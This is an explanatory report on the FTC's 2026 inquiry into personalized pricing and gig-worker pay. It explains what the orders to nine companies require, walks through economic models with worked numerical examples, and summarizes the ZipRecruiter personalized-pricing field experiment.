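# The FTC's 2026 inquiry into personalized pricing and gig-worker pay

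## The October 2026 orders and the terms they use

Personalized pricing means setting a price for one customer using data about that customer, such as past purchases, online browsing or home address. Gig workers take jobs one at a time through an app, usually as independent contractors, and the company behind the app offers pay for each job. Personalized pay means setting that offer using data about the worker. Both practices worry regulators because a company that knows a lot about someone may be able to work out the most they would pay or the least they would accept, while that person cannot see how the price or pay was set.

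On 28 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency responsible for consumer protection and for part of antitrust enforcement, began a study of personalized pricing and gig-worker pay. The FTC (2026) announced that day that it had ordered nine companies to provide detailed information about their use of personal data. They are the airlines Delta, United and JetBlue; the ride-share companies Uber and Lyft; the delivery companies DoorDash and Instacart; and the retailers Walmart and Target. Walmart also runs a delivery service, Spark, whose drivers carry orders from its stores to customers' homes. In February 2026 FTC commissioners Meador and Ferguson described the Spark app as "like many other gig apps".

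The FTC voted 2-0 to issue the orders, according to *FTC Orders 9 Companies to Explain Personalized Pricing* (2026), an account of the announcement on the news blog Bot Mutiny. The two voters were probably the only active commissioners. The FTC had five commissioners in 2024 but only two active ones by May 2026, according to the law blog Retail Consumer Products Law (2026).

The FTC has not accused any of the nine companies of breaking the law. In its announcement, it described what companies "may" be doing, as Bot Mutiny notes, but did not say whether any of them does it. Delta, JetBlue and Instacart have told reporters that they do not.

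### One ride, four prices

Companies change prices for many reasons that have nothing to do with who is buying. To see which of them matter here, suppose that a ride-share company normally charges $20 for a trip from a train station to an airport. (All the figures in this example are hypothetical.)

A storm comes in, ride requests exceed the supply of drivers, and the company raises the fare to $28 for everyone who opens the app at the station at that moment. This is dynamic pricing, in which the price changes over time with supply and demand but is the same for every customer at a given place and moment. The company needs to know how many people want a ride and how many cars are nearby, but nothing about any particular rider.

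In a randomized price test, a company assigns prices to customers at random to see how price affects sales. Suppose the same company wants to know, on a quiet afternoon, how many riders it would lose by charging $22 instead of $20. It randomly shows half the riders a $20 fare and the other half a $22 fare. If 60 of every 100 riders book at $20 and 57 of every 100 book at $22, the company takes in $1,200 per hundred riders at the lower fare and $1,254 at the higher one, so the higher fare brings in more money. Two riders in the same place may see different fares, but nothing about either rider explains the difference. Instacart has described its grocery price tests as "limited, short-term, and randomized", according to James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*.

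The company may also offer students the trip for $16. This fare depends on only one fact about the rider, which the rider normally volunteers, and every student gets the same fare. Economists call this group pricing.

Suppose a rider has made this trip on thirty Friday evenings, has never turned down a fare below $30, and usually books within seconds. The company's software uses that record to estimate her willingness to pay, meaning the highest price at which she would still buy, at about $27. The company quotes her $26, but quotes $20 to a stranger beside her who has no such history. Of these practices, only this one is personalized pricing in the strict sense.

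Group prices gradually become personal prices as the groups shrink. A company that records ten yes-or-no facts about each rider (student or not, new phone or not, downtown address or not) can sort its riders into 2^10, or 1,024, groups. Twenty such facts produce more than one million groups, so in a city with a million riders the average group holds about one person. No particular number of facts separates a discount for students from a price for one student, but as the company adds facts, riders become unable to name the group they are in.

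Randomized tests can also lead to personal prices. If the company breaks down the results of its $20 and $22 test by type of rider, it may find that frequent business travelers book just as often at the higher fare while students book less often. The next month, it can use that data to charge the business travelers $22 instead of assigning their fares at random.

A fare can combine all of these. The company might start from $20, add $8 for the storm, subtract $4 for a student and add a personal adjustment of $3, and the rider would see only the total of $27. As James points out, a price difference alone does not establish that a company used anyone's personal data. Under dynamic pricing, two riders could see different fares just because they made their requests a few seconds apart. Only someone who can see what went into the calculation can tell these cases apart, which is the main reason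 for demanding records from the companies.

### Where the definitions part ways

Regulators and lawyers do not all define personalized pricing the same way. In August 2026 the FTC defined it as using personal data to charge what a company "believes an individual consumer is willing to spend". This is narrower than the ordinary meaning of the term. Suppose the ride-share company adds $3 to the fare of a rider who often keeps drivers waiting. The surcharge is a personalized price in the ordinary sense because it is based on data about one customer. But it seems to fall outside the August definition, because the company is recovering a cost rather than guessing what the rider would pay.

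Other definitions are wider. *When Pricing Gets Personal* (Hamilton, Collins and Olsen, 2026), an article for antitrust lawyers, includes the use of consumer-specific data "to set or steer individualized prices or promotions". This wording covers a coupon that a company sends to one shopper because of that shopper's history, even though the shelf price is the same for everybody. The word "steer" also covers the use of personal data to decide which products a shopper sees first. The National Law Review relays a hypothetical case from FTC staff in which a store identifies a shopper as a new parent and puts its more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of search results. Each thermometer costs the same whoever buys it, but the parent is more likely to pay more.

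The name of the practice is also disputed. The FTC called it "surveillance pricing" when it first studied the subject in 2024. Insurance Journal's *FTC Looking Into Targeted Pricing Based on Personal Data* (2024) reports that all five commissioners voted for that study, but the two Republicans preferred "personalized pricing". One of them, Melissa Holyoak, objected to the "negative connotations" of "surveillance", as quoted in *FTC issues orders to eight companies seeking information on surveillance pricing*, a summary by the law firm Hunton. The other, Andrew Ferguson, now chairs the agency, which has adopted the name they preferred. Critics of the practice mostly still call it "surveillance pricing". The choice of name implies a judgment about whether the practice is harmful, but does little to settle which practices count.

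### The same ride from the driver's seat

Suppose the company sets the driver's pay for the airport trip using the miles, the expected minutes and the number of drivers nearby, and arrives at $14. Any driver in the same spot would get the same offer. Instacart says it pays its shoppers, who pick and deliver groceries, in roughly this way. KSL's *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data* reports that the company told the Associated Press it bases pay only on criteria such as distance, number of items and expected shopping time.

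Personalized pay would instead depend on each driver's history. One driver has accepted nearly every offer above $11 for the past three months, while another regularly declines anything under $15. The company can use those records to estimate each driver's reservation pay, the lowest amount at which that driver would take the job. It could then offer the airport trip to the first driver for $12 and, if that driver is busy, offer the same trip to the second for $15.50.

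This does not have to involve the customer's fare. If the rider pays $26, the company keeps $14 when the first driver takes the trip and $10.50 when the second one does. A company that personalizes both fares and pay can widen the gap between them by raising the fare or lowering the pay, and neither the rider nor the driver sees the other half of the transaction.

The FTC described something similar in its announcement, saying that ride-share and delivery companies "may pay their workers shifting compensation offers based on opaque formulas". It said these companies might use personal data such as how drivers use their phones and which offers they have accepted. Ferguson said that consumers deserve to know whether a company is estimating the most they would pay, and that workers deserve to know whether it is estimating the least they would take (Smalley, 2026, *FTC to probe major companies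 over personalized pricing and pay*).

A company can also affect a driver's earnings without changing the pay for any trip. Suppose it has two jobs to assign, a $30 trip to the airport and a $6 trip across town, and the pay for each is fixed regardless of who drives. If the company's software gives the airport trip to a driver who would otherwise log off for the night, and the short trip to one who reliably keeps working, personal data has affected what both of them earn. Assigning jobs this way is similar to putting the expensive thermometers on the first page.

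### What the companies must hand over

The nine orders seem to share a single text, with a blank for the company's name. AiSeek's *FTC orders nine companies to explain personalized-pricing practices* (2026), a machine-written news summary, gives its length as 15 pages. *FTC orders Uber, Walmart and others to explain prices and worker pay* (Richards, 2026), an article on a site that covers class-action lawsuits, has the fullest account of its contents.

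Richards reports that a company whose prices depend on personal information must explain step by step how it arrives at them, and identify the tools and data it uses. The company must also explain when its employees override the result. A description of the software alone would omit this part of how the company sets prices, such as a manager's ability to lower a fare by hand or switch off a rule that produces embarrassing prices.

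According to Richards, the FTC counts all of the following as personal information:

- how much someone earns
- where they are, including their ZIP code
- what they have bought and what they have looked at online
- which phone, computer or other device they use
- any estimate of their willingness to pay
- whatever else a company infers from such data

Because the final item covers inferences, a score derived from a customer's browsing history is itself personal information. Without the words about inference, a company could delete the history, keep only the score (say, 0.3 on a scale of price sensitivity), and answer that it uses no browsing data in pricing.

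The definition is also broad because it includes location. A retailer that charges more in one ZIP code than in the next is using location, even though every shopper in a given store pays the same price. Taken literally, the questions therefore cover group pricing as well as personalized pricing in the strict sense. That is reasonable for fact-finding, since the FTC can sort the practices once it has seen them. But a company could truthfully report such a system and still maintain that it sets no individual prices.

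Loyalty programs raise a similar difficulty. The FTC wants to know whether prices vary from person to person based on participation in these programs. Many shoppers would use "member deal" for both a group price, which anyone can get by signing up, and a personal price, such as a discount that a company calculates from one member's purchases. A membership number also links a shopper's purchases over months or years, creating a record that a company could use to estimate willingness to pay.

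The companies must turn over internal documents going back to January 2023, and studies and A/B tests on pricing and pay going back to January 2021. (An A/B test, such as a randomized price test, compares two versions of something, usually assigned at random.) The longer period covers experiments that companies have since dropped, such as Instacart's price tests. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, notes that Instacart ended those tests after criticism and FTC scrutiny. The request should also reveal any tests that other companies ran but never announced.

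Each company must also describe the costs and benefits of its practices for customers and workers, and supply the exact wording of any notice telling people that their data affects prices. The wording matters because, under a policy statement the FTC proposed in August 2026, setting a personalized price without telling the customer could violate the FTC Act.

The FTC also asks gig companies how personal data shapes the pay they offer for each job and which workers receive which offers. These questions cover both mechanisms in the driver example. The companies must also show how much of a customer's payment goes to the worker and how much they keep, which could help the FTC check whether a higher fare reaches the driver. In January 2025, the FTC had already asked the public whether companies were using such tools to set the pay of gig workers or employees, according to the National Law Review,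 but replying was voluntary.

The FTC defines "workers" to include gig workers and independent contractors, but not employees with a fixed salary, or with an hourly wage and a set schedule. The definition therefore covers a DoorDash courier but not a salaried Target store manager. It would also seem to cover Walmart's delivery drivers, because the FTC commissioners describe Spark, the app those drivers use, as a gig app, although the FTC's public remarks about pay concern ride-share and delivery companies.

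The FTC's announcement says the agency wants to learn whether prices vary with "analysis of personal data by superintelligence algorithms", a phrase that Smalley and others quote. The wording is puzzling because superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence far beyond human ability, which pricing a taxi ride does not require. The FTC's questions do not depend on the term, so a company could not avoid answering on the ground that its software falls short of superintelligence. According to Richards, the questions cover any system that uses personal information to set or adjust prices. A fixed rule that adds $2 for customers in certain ZIP codes would count. So would a statistical model that estimates from past purchases how likely someone is to buy at a given price, or a machine-learning system that finds its own patterns in thousands of such records. Even a spreadsheet would count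 if a company used it to turn purchase histories into prices. For pay, the systems covered would probably be the programs that calculate offers and those that decide which driver sees them.

### How a Section 6(b) study works

The FTC's power to demand this information comes from Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the 1914 law that created the agency. Section 6(b) allows the commission to require "annual or special ... reports or answers in writing to specific questions". The FTC does not need to suspect wrongdoing, and for decades it has used Section 6(b) for broad industry studies with no specific law enforcement purpose.

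A study starts with a resolution in which the commissioners authorize the use of compulsory process on a given subject, meaning demands that a court can enforce. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report*, sent in 2024, cites such a resolution and then directs the company to file a special report containing the listed information and documents. The 2026 resolution concerns the "Use of Personal Data to Set Prices and Compensation" and has the same matter number as the 2024 study, P246202.

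The shared number is a little odd, because Ferguson had announced that he was closing the earlier study. In 2024 the FTC sent its questions to intermediaries, firms that offer pricing tools and advice to other businesses. The agency now says it "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" that way. The 2026 orders go to companies that set prices and workers' pay.

A company has 45 days from receiving an FTC order to respond. If it doesn't, the FTC can ask a federal court to compel it. The court would then be enforcing the demand for information, without ruling on whether the company's prices are lawful.

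The FTC plans to report what it learns from the companies' answers only in aggregate or anonymous form, according to Richards. This protects trade secrets such as pricing formulas, but it will limit what outsiders learn. Aggregation is also difficult with only nine recipients in four lines of business. If the FTC published a total for the two ride-share companies, Uber could subtract its own figure to get Lyft's. To prevent that, the staff might have to combine companies whose businesses have little in common, and a combined figure for airlines and grocery delivery would be of little use for understanding either. Descriptions of practices, with the names removed, may be more useful than statistics.

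Bot Mutiny reports, citing Reuters, that the FTC intends to eventually publish a study to inform regulators and lawmakers. Lawmakers matter because the FTC has said it lacks the authority to ban personalized pricing in all circumstances.

Companies have 45 days to respond, so an order received on 28 October 2026 is due on 12 December, a Saturday. Some of the nine companies may have slightly longer. On the day of the announcement, a Delta spokesperson said the airline would review its order once it had received it, which suggests that its 45 days had not yet begun (Wenk, 2026, *FTC orders companies including Delta to turn over data on personalized pricing*). As of 5 December, none of the companies has reached its deadline. News coverage from the first days after the announcement mentions neither an extension nor a court challenge, and the FTC has given no public timetable for releasing its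 findings.

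## What economic models predict about personalized prices and pay

Economists study personalized pricing as a kind of price discrimination, which means charging customers different prices for reasons other than cost. In the extreme case, called perfect price discrimination, a seller charges each customer exactly what the product is worth to them. Arthur Pigou analyzed that case in 1920, when no seller could come close to achieving it. Data about individuals brings sellers closer, and much of the recent theory examines how this affects customers.

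### One seller, five customers

Suppose five customers value a product at $10, $8, $6, $4 and $3, and supplying it costs the seller nothing. If the seller must charge everyone the same price, it earns the most at $6, when three people buy and it makes $18. At either $8 or $4 it would make $16. The customer who would have paid $10 gains $4 and the one who would have paid $8 gains $2, so consumer surplus, the sum of all buyers' gains, is $6. The other two customers don't buy, even though both value the product at more than it costs to supply.

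Now suppose the seller has data that separates some customers from others.

| Groups the seller can tell apart | Prices | Buyers | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6 | 3 | $18 | $6 |
| $10, $8, $6 / $4, $3 | $6, $3 | 5 | $24 | $7 |
| $10 / $8, $6 / $4, $3 | $10, $6, $3 | 5 | $28 | $3 |
| Every customer | What each would pay | 5 | $31 | $0 |

The two-group split lets the seller offer $3 to the customers it had priced out, without cutting the price for anyone else. One of them gains a dollar and nobody loses. But once all five customers are buying, better data can't bring in more of them, and the seller can only use it to charge more to people who would have bought anyway. The top customer's price goes from $6 to $10.

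Coarse data does not always help consumers. If the seller separates the $10 and $8 customers from the other three, it charges the first group $8 each and the second group $3 each. It earns $25, and consumer surplus is $6, the same as with a single price. The seller would prefer this split to the one in the table because it earns $1 more.

Dubé and Misra (2023), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, work through a similar case with six customers. Consumer surplus rises from $3 to $4 when the seller splits them into three groups, but falls to zero under perfect price discrimination. They doubt that sellers will achieve perfect discrimination, because shoppers' choices have a random element that purchase history can't predict.

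Average prices are a poor guide to these effects. Three buyers pay $6 each under the single price, and five pay an average of $6.20 under perfect personalization. The average rises by only 20 cents, even though consumers lose their entire surplus.

### How much depends on the kind of data

*The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2013) proved that, depending on what data a monopolist has about its customers, any combination of profit and consumer surplus is possible within three limits: customers don't end up worse off than if they had bought nothing, the seller earns at least what a single price would bring, and the two together don't exceed the total value available. In the example, consumer surplus could therefore be anything from zero to $13, which is the $31 available minus the $18 the seller can always earn.

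Reaching $13 takes an odd way of sorting people. Suppose there are six customers at each valuation, thirty in all.

- The first group has all six of the $3 customers and three from each other valuation. A price of $3 sells to all eighteen and brings in $54. A price of $6 sells to nine and also brings in $54, so the seller loses nothing by charging $3.
- The second group has the three remaining $4 customers and two each at $6, $8 and $10. Prices of $4 and $6 both bring in $36, so the seller can charge $4.
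- The last three customers, one each at $6, $8 and $10, pay $6.

The seller earns $108, the same as it would earn from these thirty people at a single price of $6. But all thirty now buy, nobody pays more than $6, and consumer surplus is $78, or $13 for every five customers. The method works by mixing just enough high-value customers into each low-price group. A seller with full data would never sort people this way, because it could earn far more by separating them. Someone else would have to hold the data and give the seller only the group labels. Bergemann and colleagues imagine an internet company that does this for its users' benefit. Other ways of sorting the same people would leave them with no surplus, while the seller still earned only $108.

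A regulator rarely knows what data a company already holds or will collect next. Farboodi, Haghpanah and Shourideh (2025), in *Good Data and Bad Data*, therefore ask when additional data always hurts, whatever the seller already knows. They find that it does under some common assumptions about demand, including the straight-line demand that Pigou studied.

To see why, suppose one group of customers buys 12 − *p* units at a price of *p* dollars and another buys 8 − *p*, again with no costs. The best single price for the seller is $5. It sells ten units for $50, and consumer surplus is $29. If the seller can tell the groups apart, it charges the first group $6 and the second $4. It still sells ten units, now for $52, but consumer surplus falls to $26. Customers lose $3 and the seller gains $2. The total falls by $1 because some units go to people who value them less than the people who would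 have bought them at the single price.

Imperfect data causes the same kind of harm, but less of it. If the seller misclassifies a third of each group, it charges $5.33 and $4.67, and consumer surplus is about $28.67. Unlike in the five-customer example, both groups were already buying at the single price, so the data doesn't open up a new market.

### One platform, five drivers

The same arithmetic applies to pay. Suppose a ride-share platform has five trips to fill, each worth $16 to it, and five drivers would accept as little as $6, $8, $10, $12 and $13. The most profitable single rate for the platform is $10. At that rate, three drivers work, the platform earns $18 after paying them, and the drivers' surplus (their pay minus the least they would have accepted) is $6.

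The platform leaves two trips unfilled because hiring a fourth driver would mean raising the rate to $12 for everyone. It would make $4 on the extra trip but pay $2 more on each of the other three, so its profit would fall by $2. Economists call this kind of power over pay monopsony. *Labor Market Monopsony* (Kline, 2025), a review of the theory, traces it to employers' imperfect information about workers' other options. A platform that posts one rate can't tell which driver would have accepted $6.

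If the platform knows each driver's reservation pay, it can offer each driver exactly that amount. All five drivers work, the platform earns $31 and the drivers' surplus is zero. Average pay falls only slightly, from $10 to $9.80. Coarser data can help drivers, just as it helped customers. A rate of $10 for the first three drivers and $13 for the other two brings driver surplus to $7.

Employment rises only if there are five trips to fill. If only three riders want a car, the platform calls the same three drivers as before and pays them $6, $8 and $10 instead of $10 each. Nobody new finds work, and the drivers earn $6 less in total, which the platform keeps. On a ride-share app, personalized pay therefore creates more work only if riders are already waiting for cars or if lower fares attract more riders.

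### Learning what a driver will accept

In practice, a platform has to infer reservation pay from the offers that drivers accept and refuse. *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Kala 2026), a preliminary draft, models this as a game with one driver and two trips. The driver is either choosy or easygoing, and the platform doesn't know which. It makes an offer for the first trip, sees whether the driver accepts, and makes an offer for the second.

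Suppose the rider pays $20 for each of two trips, a choosy driver will accept no less than $12, and an easygoing driver will accept $8. Three-quarters of drivers are easygoing, and everyone values a dollar from the second trip at 90 cents now. If the platform opens at $8, an easygoing driver has a reason to refuse, because refusing makes her look choosy and gets her $12 next time. That extra $4 is worth $3.60 today, so the platform has to open at $11.60 before she will accept. Choosy drivers still refuse, which lets the platform tell the two groups apart. On the second trip, it offers $12 to the drivers who refused and cuts its offer to $8 for those who accepted.

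In Kala's model, sorting drivers this way is worthwhile for the platform only if enough of them are easygoing. With these figures, the cutoff is (20 − 12)/(20 − 8), or two-thirds. Below that, the platform would lose too much from choosy drivers turning down the first trip, so it pays everyone $12 for both trips.

Drivers who think only about the current trip do worse. They accept $8 at the start, and the cutoff drops to about half. If 60 percent of drivers are easygoing, a forward-looking easygoing driver gets $12 twice, while a shortsighted one gets $8 twice. Kala concludes that drivers can resist by refusing some offers they would be glad to take.

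It's less obvious that the platform gains. If three-quarters of drivers are easygoing and look ahead, it earns an average of $16.20 per driver over the two trips. It would earn $17.10 if it could commit to a flat $8 and ignore drivers' histories, even though choosy drivers would never work. If drivers were shortsighted, it would earn $18.90 by using their histories. In this setup, using histories raises the platform's earnings only if drivers don't adjust to it, which gives a platform a reason to keep its formula opaque. Pay falls between the first trip and the second, but an easygoing driver who looks ahead still does better than under the flat $8, so the model does not establish that every algorithm pays less than the fixed rates it replaces.

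*Preference-aware compensation policies for crowdsourced on-demand services* (2025) describes a method that estimates how likely each type of worker is to accept an offer and chooses the pay that maximizes the platform's profit. In simulations based on real ride-hailing data, performance improved by 8 percent when workers cared little about location and by 20 percent when they cared a lot. In other tests, most of the benefit depended on telling types of workers apart, and performance fell sharply when the algorithm used a single formula for everyone.

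When a platform is unsure of the lowest pay a driver will accept, drivers can keep some pay above that minimum. For the same $16 trip, suppose a driver has an even chance of accepting $10, and each extra dollar multiplies the odds of acceptance by about 2.7. The platform earns the most on average by offering about $11.30, which she accepts 79 percent of the time. As the platform's predictions improve, its offer moves closer to her minimum.

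### When sellers compete

A seller with no rivals can charge a customer up to what the product is worth to them. Competition lowers that limit to the price at which the customer would switch to the next best offer, and this changes many of the results so far.

In a simple model, two ride services, A and B, have no costs. Every customer uses one or the other, half prefer each, and the strength of their preference is spread evenly from $0 to $10. If each company must set a single price, both charge $10. A company that cut its price slightly would gain revenue from customers who switched to it, but lose as much on the customers it already had.

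With personalized prices, A can charge a customer who prefers it by $4 no more than $4, because B would go as low as $0 to win her. Each customer pays the amount of their own preference, which averages $5 and is never more than $10. Jacques Thisse and Xavier Vives made this argument in 1988, and it is the main theoretical reason to think that personalized pricing could help customers. *Personalized Pricing and Competition* (Rhodes and Zhou, 2024) examines how far it holds.

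Personalized pricing can raise prices for some customers when many people barely care which service they use. Suppose that the share of customers with a preference above *g* dollars is (1 − *g*/10)³, so that only one in eight has a preference stronger than $5, instead of half. A small price cut now wins over far more customers, so the single price falls to $3.33. Personalized prices average $2.50, so customers as a group still gain, but the roughly 30 percent with a preference above $3.33 pay more than they would under the single price.

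Suppose only A has the data. B posts a single price, and A sees it and then makes each customer a separate offer. The table shows the average cost to a customer, including both the price and any value lost by using the service they like less.

| Who personalizes | Preferences spread evenly | Most preferences weak |
|---|---|---|
| Neither company | $10.00 | $3.33 |
| Only A | $7.50 | $3.75 |
| Both companies | $5.00 | $2.50 |

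When most preferences are weak, customers are worst off if only one company, A, has the data. B sets its price at $2.50. A's loyal customers can no longer turn to an offer of $0, so A can charge them $2.50 plus the amount of their preference, up to $12.50. A also offers low prices to customers who slightly prefer B, and they choose the service they like less.

Rhodes and Zhou find the same ranking in simulations with several common distributions of valuations, as long as costs are low and nearly everyone buys. They suggest that customers in those conditions could benefit from a rule that either makes the company with more data share it or stops that company from personalizing prices. When costs are high, the one-sided case falls between the other two. It can also fall between them when costs are low, if strong preferences are common enough, as the first column of the table shows.

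Rhodes and Zhou show that personalized pricing can also hurt customers overall, even under competition, when enough of them would buy nothing if everyone were charged the same price. If only one seller's product is worth more to a customer than it costs to make, that seller faces no real competition for her and can charge the most she is willing to pay. Competing sellers that set a single price also tend to absorb part of any cost increase, while those that personalize prices pass it on in full to customers who have a choice of seller.

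In one of their two-company simulations, personalized pricing starts to hurt customers overall once about 18 percent of people would buy nothing if each company charged everyone the same price. In two others, the thresholds are 24 and 29 percent.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, cites Rhodes and Zhou to defend personalized grocery prices, arguing that nearly everyone buys groceries. That is true of groceries as a whole, but the result concerns a particular set of competing products, and many shoppers won't buy strawberries at $9. The argument also assumes that competing stores have about the same amount of information on each shopper, which is unlikely when a national delivery app competes with a local grocer.

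Customers might do better still if they controlled who sees their data. Rhodes and Zhou describe a model by Ali, Lewis and Vasserman in which customers with strong preferences reveal those preferences to every company except their favorite. The rivals then compete hard for these customers, the favorite can't tell that they are loyal, and every customer is better off. This requires people to manage their data company by company and to know which company would use it against them.

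### Drivers with more than one app

Rhodes and Zhou note that their model also applies to employers competing for workers. Suppose a trip is worth $20 to each of two apps and a driver prefers the first by $4. If both apps know this, the second will bid up to $20, so the first must pay at least $16. The results for customers also apply to drivers, except that drivers gain from higher pay where customers gain from lower prices. If most drivers only slightly prefer one app, pay is $16.67 when both apps post a single rate and averages $17.50 when both personalize. When only one personalizes, drivers get the equivalent of $16.25, after allowing for those who end up on the app they like less.

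This protects a driver only if both apps have a trip for her at the same moment and both companies know which one she prefers. A company that sees her accept a low offer may not know whether she has a better one open on her other phone. A second app with no passengers nearby doesn't raise the first app's offer.

Platforms can also hold down pay without personalizing it. *Monopsony Power in the Gig Economy* (Fisher, 2025) models a ride-share platform that sets one fare and one commission rate. A driver's hourly earnings are the fare per hour with a passenger, times the share she keeps, times the fraction of her working time she has a passenger. If the fare is $60 an hour, she keeps 60 percent, and she has a passenger half the time, she earns $18 an hour.

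In this model, the platform's power depends on how strongly drivers respond to earnings. Fisher calculates from public data on Uber that a 1 percent fall in hourly earnings would reduce the hours drivers supply by about 4.27 percent. The share that drivers keep is then 4.27/5.27, or 81 percent, of what it would be if the platform had no such power. If more drivers switched between apps and the response rose to 9 percent, the figure would rise to 90 percent.

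In Fisher's model, riders don't get the difference, because lower fares would bring in more requests than drivers could handle quickly. A ban on personalized pay would leave this source of power in place. The formula also shows that pay per trip can mislead, since a driver who gets 5 percent less per trip but spends 10 percent more of her time with passengers earns more per hour.

### Who gains, and under what assumptions

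The strongest case for personalization is that it serves people whom a single price or rate leaves out. In the five-customer and five-driver examples, the total gain of $7 comes entirely from the two people who couldn't buy or wouldn't work before. Where nobody was left out, as with Pigou's two groups, there is no such gain. *Driving the Drivers* (Chen, Luo and Yuan, 2022) studies a ride-hailing company in Asia whose algorithm favored some drivers, who earned 8 percent more per hour. In its model, removing the preference would cut the total surplus of the platform, riders and drivers by 7 percent in the short term, but by very little in the long run, once fares had adjusted.

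Supporters also argue that poorer customers pay less. That is plausible for a monopoly, because people with less money usually can't pay as much. Under competition, though, prices depend on how much a customer prefers one seller to another. As Rhodes and Zhou point out, someone who values both products highly is probably rich, and gets a low price because either seller would do. By the same logic, a poor customer with only one store in reach could pay a high price. Even where poorer customers pay less, whether that makes up for a fall in total consumer surplus is a value judgment. Dubé and Misra show how to make that judgment explicit, using measures that give more weight to customers with little surplus.

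Critics object to the transfer from customers and workers to companies, which is largest when a company has precise data and little competition. The simple examples also leave out the waste that occurs when data costs more than the value it adds. The seller with five customers would pay up to $13 for perfect data because it would raise profit from $18 to $31, although the data adds only $7 of value overall. If the data cost $10 to collect, the seller would buy it, and the seller and customers together would be $3 worse off. Competing companies can waste money in the same way. The CCIA itself cites Thisse and Vives's finding that rivals get drawn into targeted pricing even when it lowers their profits.

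Customers also put effort into avoiding high personalized prices. The FTC's proposed policy statement lists private browsing, virtual private networks and switching stores as ways to do so. If four of the five customers each used up $2 worth of time and trouble this way, the $8 total would exceed the $7 gain. The equivalent for drivers is turning down a worthwhile trip to look choosy, which also leaves a passenger waiting.

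Critics of personalized pay also question what reservation pay measures. LPE Project's *Surveillance Wages* warns that an employer could use data on a worker's debts to offer her lower pay, knowing that she is less free to leave. Dubal's *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023) argues that such systems undermine workers' economic stability. In the example, the driver who would accept $6 might enjoy driving, or she might have rent due on Friday. Her surplus at $6 is zero in either case, so the model treats the two situations the same.

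## Field experiments with personalized prices and pay

Whether customers gain or lose from personalized pricing depends largely on how differently people respond to the same price, which can't be worked out from a model alone. Ordinary sales records are a poor way to measure it. For example, a ride-share company charges more in a storm, when riders also want cars more, so its records can make riders seem almost indifferent to the fare. A randomized price test avoids this problem because it assigns prices to customers by chance.

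### From random prices to personal ones

In 2015, ZipRecruiter, a website where employers pay a monthly fee to find job candidates, let economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra run such an experiment. Their article, *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, covers small employers, typically with fewer than 50 staff and one to three jobs to fill. ZipRecruiter had been charging these employers $99 a month.

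Between 28 August and 29 September, 7,867 prospective customers each saw one of ten monthly prices, chosen at random, from $19 to $399. Of those shown $99, 24 percent subscribed, compared with 11 percent of those shown $399. Sales fell by a little more than half while the price quadrupled, so monthly revenue per hundred prospects rose from about $2,400 to about $4,400.

Each employer answered questions about its business and the job, including the state, type of work and benefits, before seeing a price. Dubé and Misra turned 12 of these answers into 133 yes-or-no variables. They then used a machine-learning method that discards variables of little predictive value to estimate how likely each employer was to subscribe at any price. These estimates let them calculate the price with the highest expected revenue. Serving one more customer cost ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so more revenue meant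 more profit.

Suppose a bakery and a clinic would each have an even chance of subscribing if the service were free. Each extra $100 a month cuts the bakery's odds of subscribing by 63 percent, but the clinic's by only 33 percent. Expected revenue is then highest at about $128 for the bakery and $320 for the clinic, and at those prices each has about a 22 percent chance of subscribing. (These figures are hypothetical.)

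The best single price to charge the employers in the experiment was $327. The table shows what Dubé and Misra's model predicts for these employers, averaged over everyone who saw a price, including those who didn't buy.

| Pricing policy | Revenue per employer | Consumer surplus per employer |
|---|---|---|
| One price, $327 | $39.01 | $95.22 |
| Personal prices, no limit | $46.57 | $71.41 |
| Personal prices, at most $499 | $42.21 | $93.28 |

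Without a cap, personalized prices would raise profit by 19 percent and cut total consumer surplus by 25 percent. The prices would range from $126 to $6,292, and 63 percent of employers would see a price below $327. The rest would lose so much that employers as a group would be worse off by an average of about $24 each, while ZipRecruiter would gain less than $8 per employer. But about a quarter of these prices are above $399, the highest price tested in the experiment, so the predictions rely on guesses about how employers would react to higher prices.

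ZipRecruiter's managers were unwilling to charge more than $499. With that cap, personalized prices yield 8 percent more profit than a single price and 2 percent less consumer surplus. The company gains $3.20 per employer, which is more than the $1.94 that employers lose.

From 27 October to 17 November, ZipRecruiter tried the capped prices on new customers. It randomly assigned 1,360 small employers to the old price of $99, 1,430 to a single price of $249 and 2,485 to personal prices. The company took in an average of $22.57 per employer at $99, $37.79 at $249 and $41.59 with personal prices. The model had predicted $41.05 for personal prices, so it was accurate for employers it had not been trained on.

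The evidence that personalized prices earned more than a single price of $249 is weaker. They earned 10 percent more, with a p-value of 0.069, so a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 7 percent of the time if the two policies were equally profitable. ZipRecruiter did not test $327, so the gains of 8 and 19 percent over the best single price remain predictions.

The share of customers who "paid less" also depends on the price used for comparison. Nearly 70 percent of the employers with personal prices were shown a price below $327, but ZipRecruiter had never charged $327. None of them were shown a price below the old price of $99. Soon after the September experiment, the company raised its standard price to $249, which it kept until at least 2021. Dubé and Misra estimate that the capped personal prices would reduce consumer surplus by 11 percent compared with the $249 price.

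The CCIA cites this experiment in defense of personalized pricing, which it says "looks much more like the store offering discounts" to price-sensitive customers. That description fits ZipRecruiter's personal prices only if the company would otherwise have charged everyone about $327.

Small companies with part-time staff were the most likely to get lower prices, and companies that offered generous benefits tended to get higher ones. Dubé and Misra also compared prices using two measures that give extra weight to customers with little surplus. The capped personal prices score better than a price of $327 on both measures. They also score better than $249 on the measure with the stronger weighting, but not on the milder one.

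ZipRecruiter's managers expected no reaction from competitors, and an experiment lasting a few weeks was unlikely to detect one. The results therefore apply better to a seller with market power than to an airline on a route where a rival can match its fares. The employers also had little reason to distort their answers, because ZipRecruiter did not publish its prices and an employer that misdescribed its job would have received worse candidates. Shoppers who knew that their answers affected the price might answer differently.

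### What different kinds of data are worth

A rule limiting the data that ZipRecruiter could use might not have helped its customers. Dubé and Misra sorted the registration answers into six groups and worked out the most profitable prices for 62 combinations of them, without a cap. Bergemann and colleagues had proved that some ways of sorting customers would make them better off, but all 62 combinations left customers with less total surplus than a single price did, by between 13 and about 30 percent.

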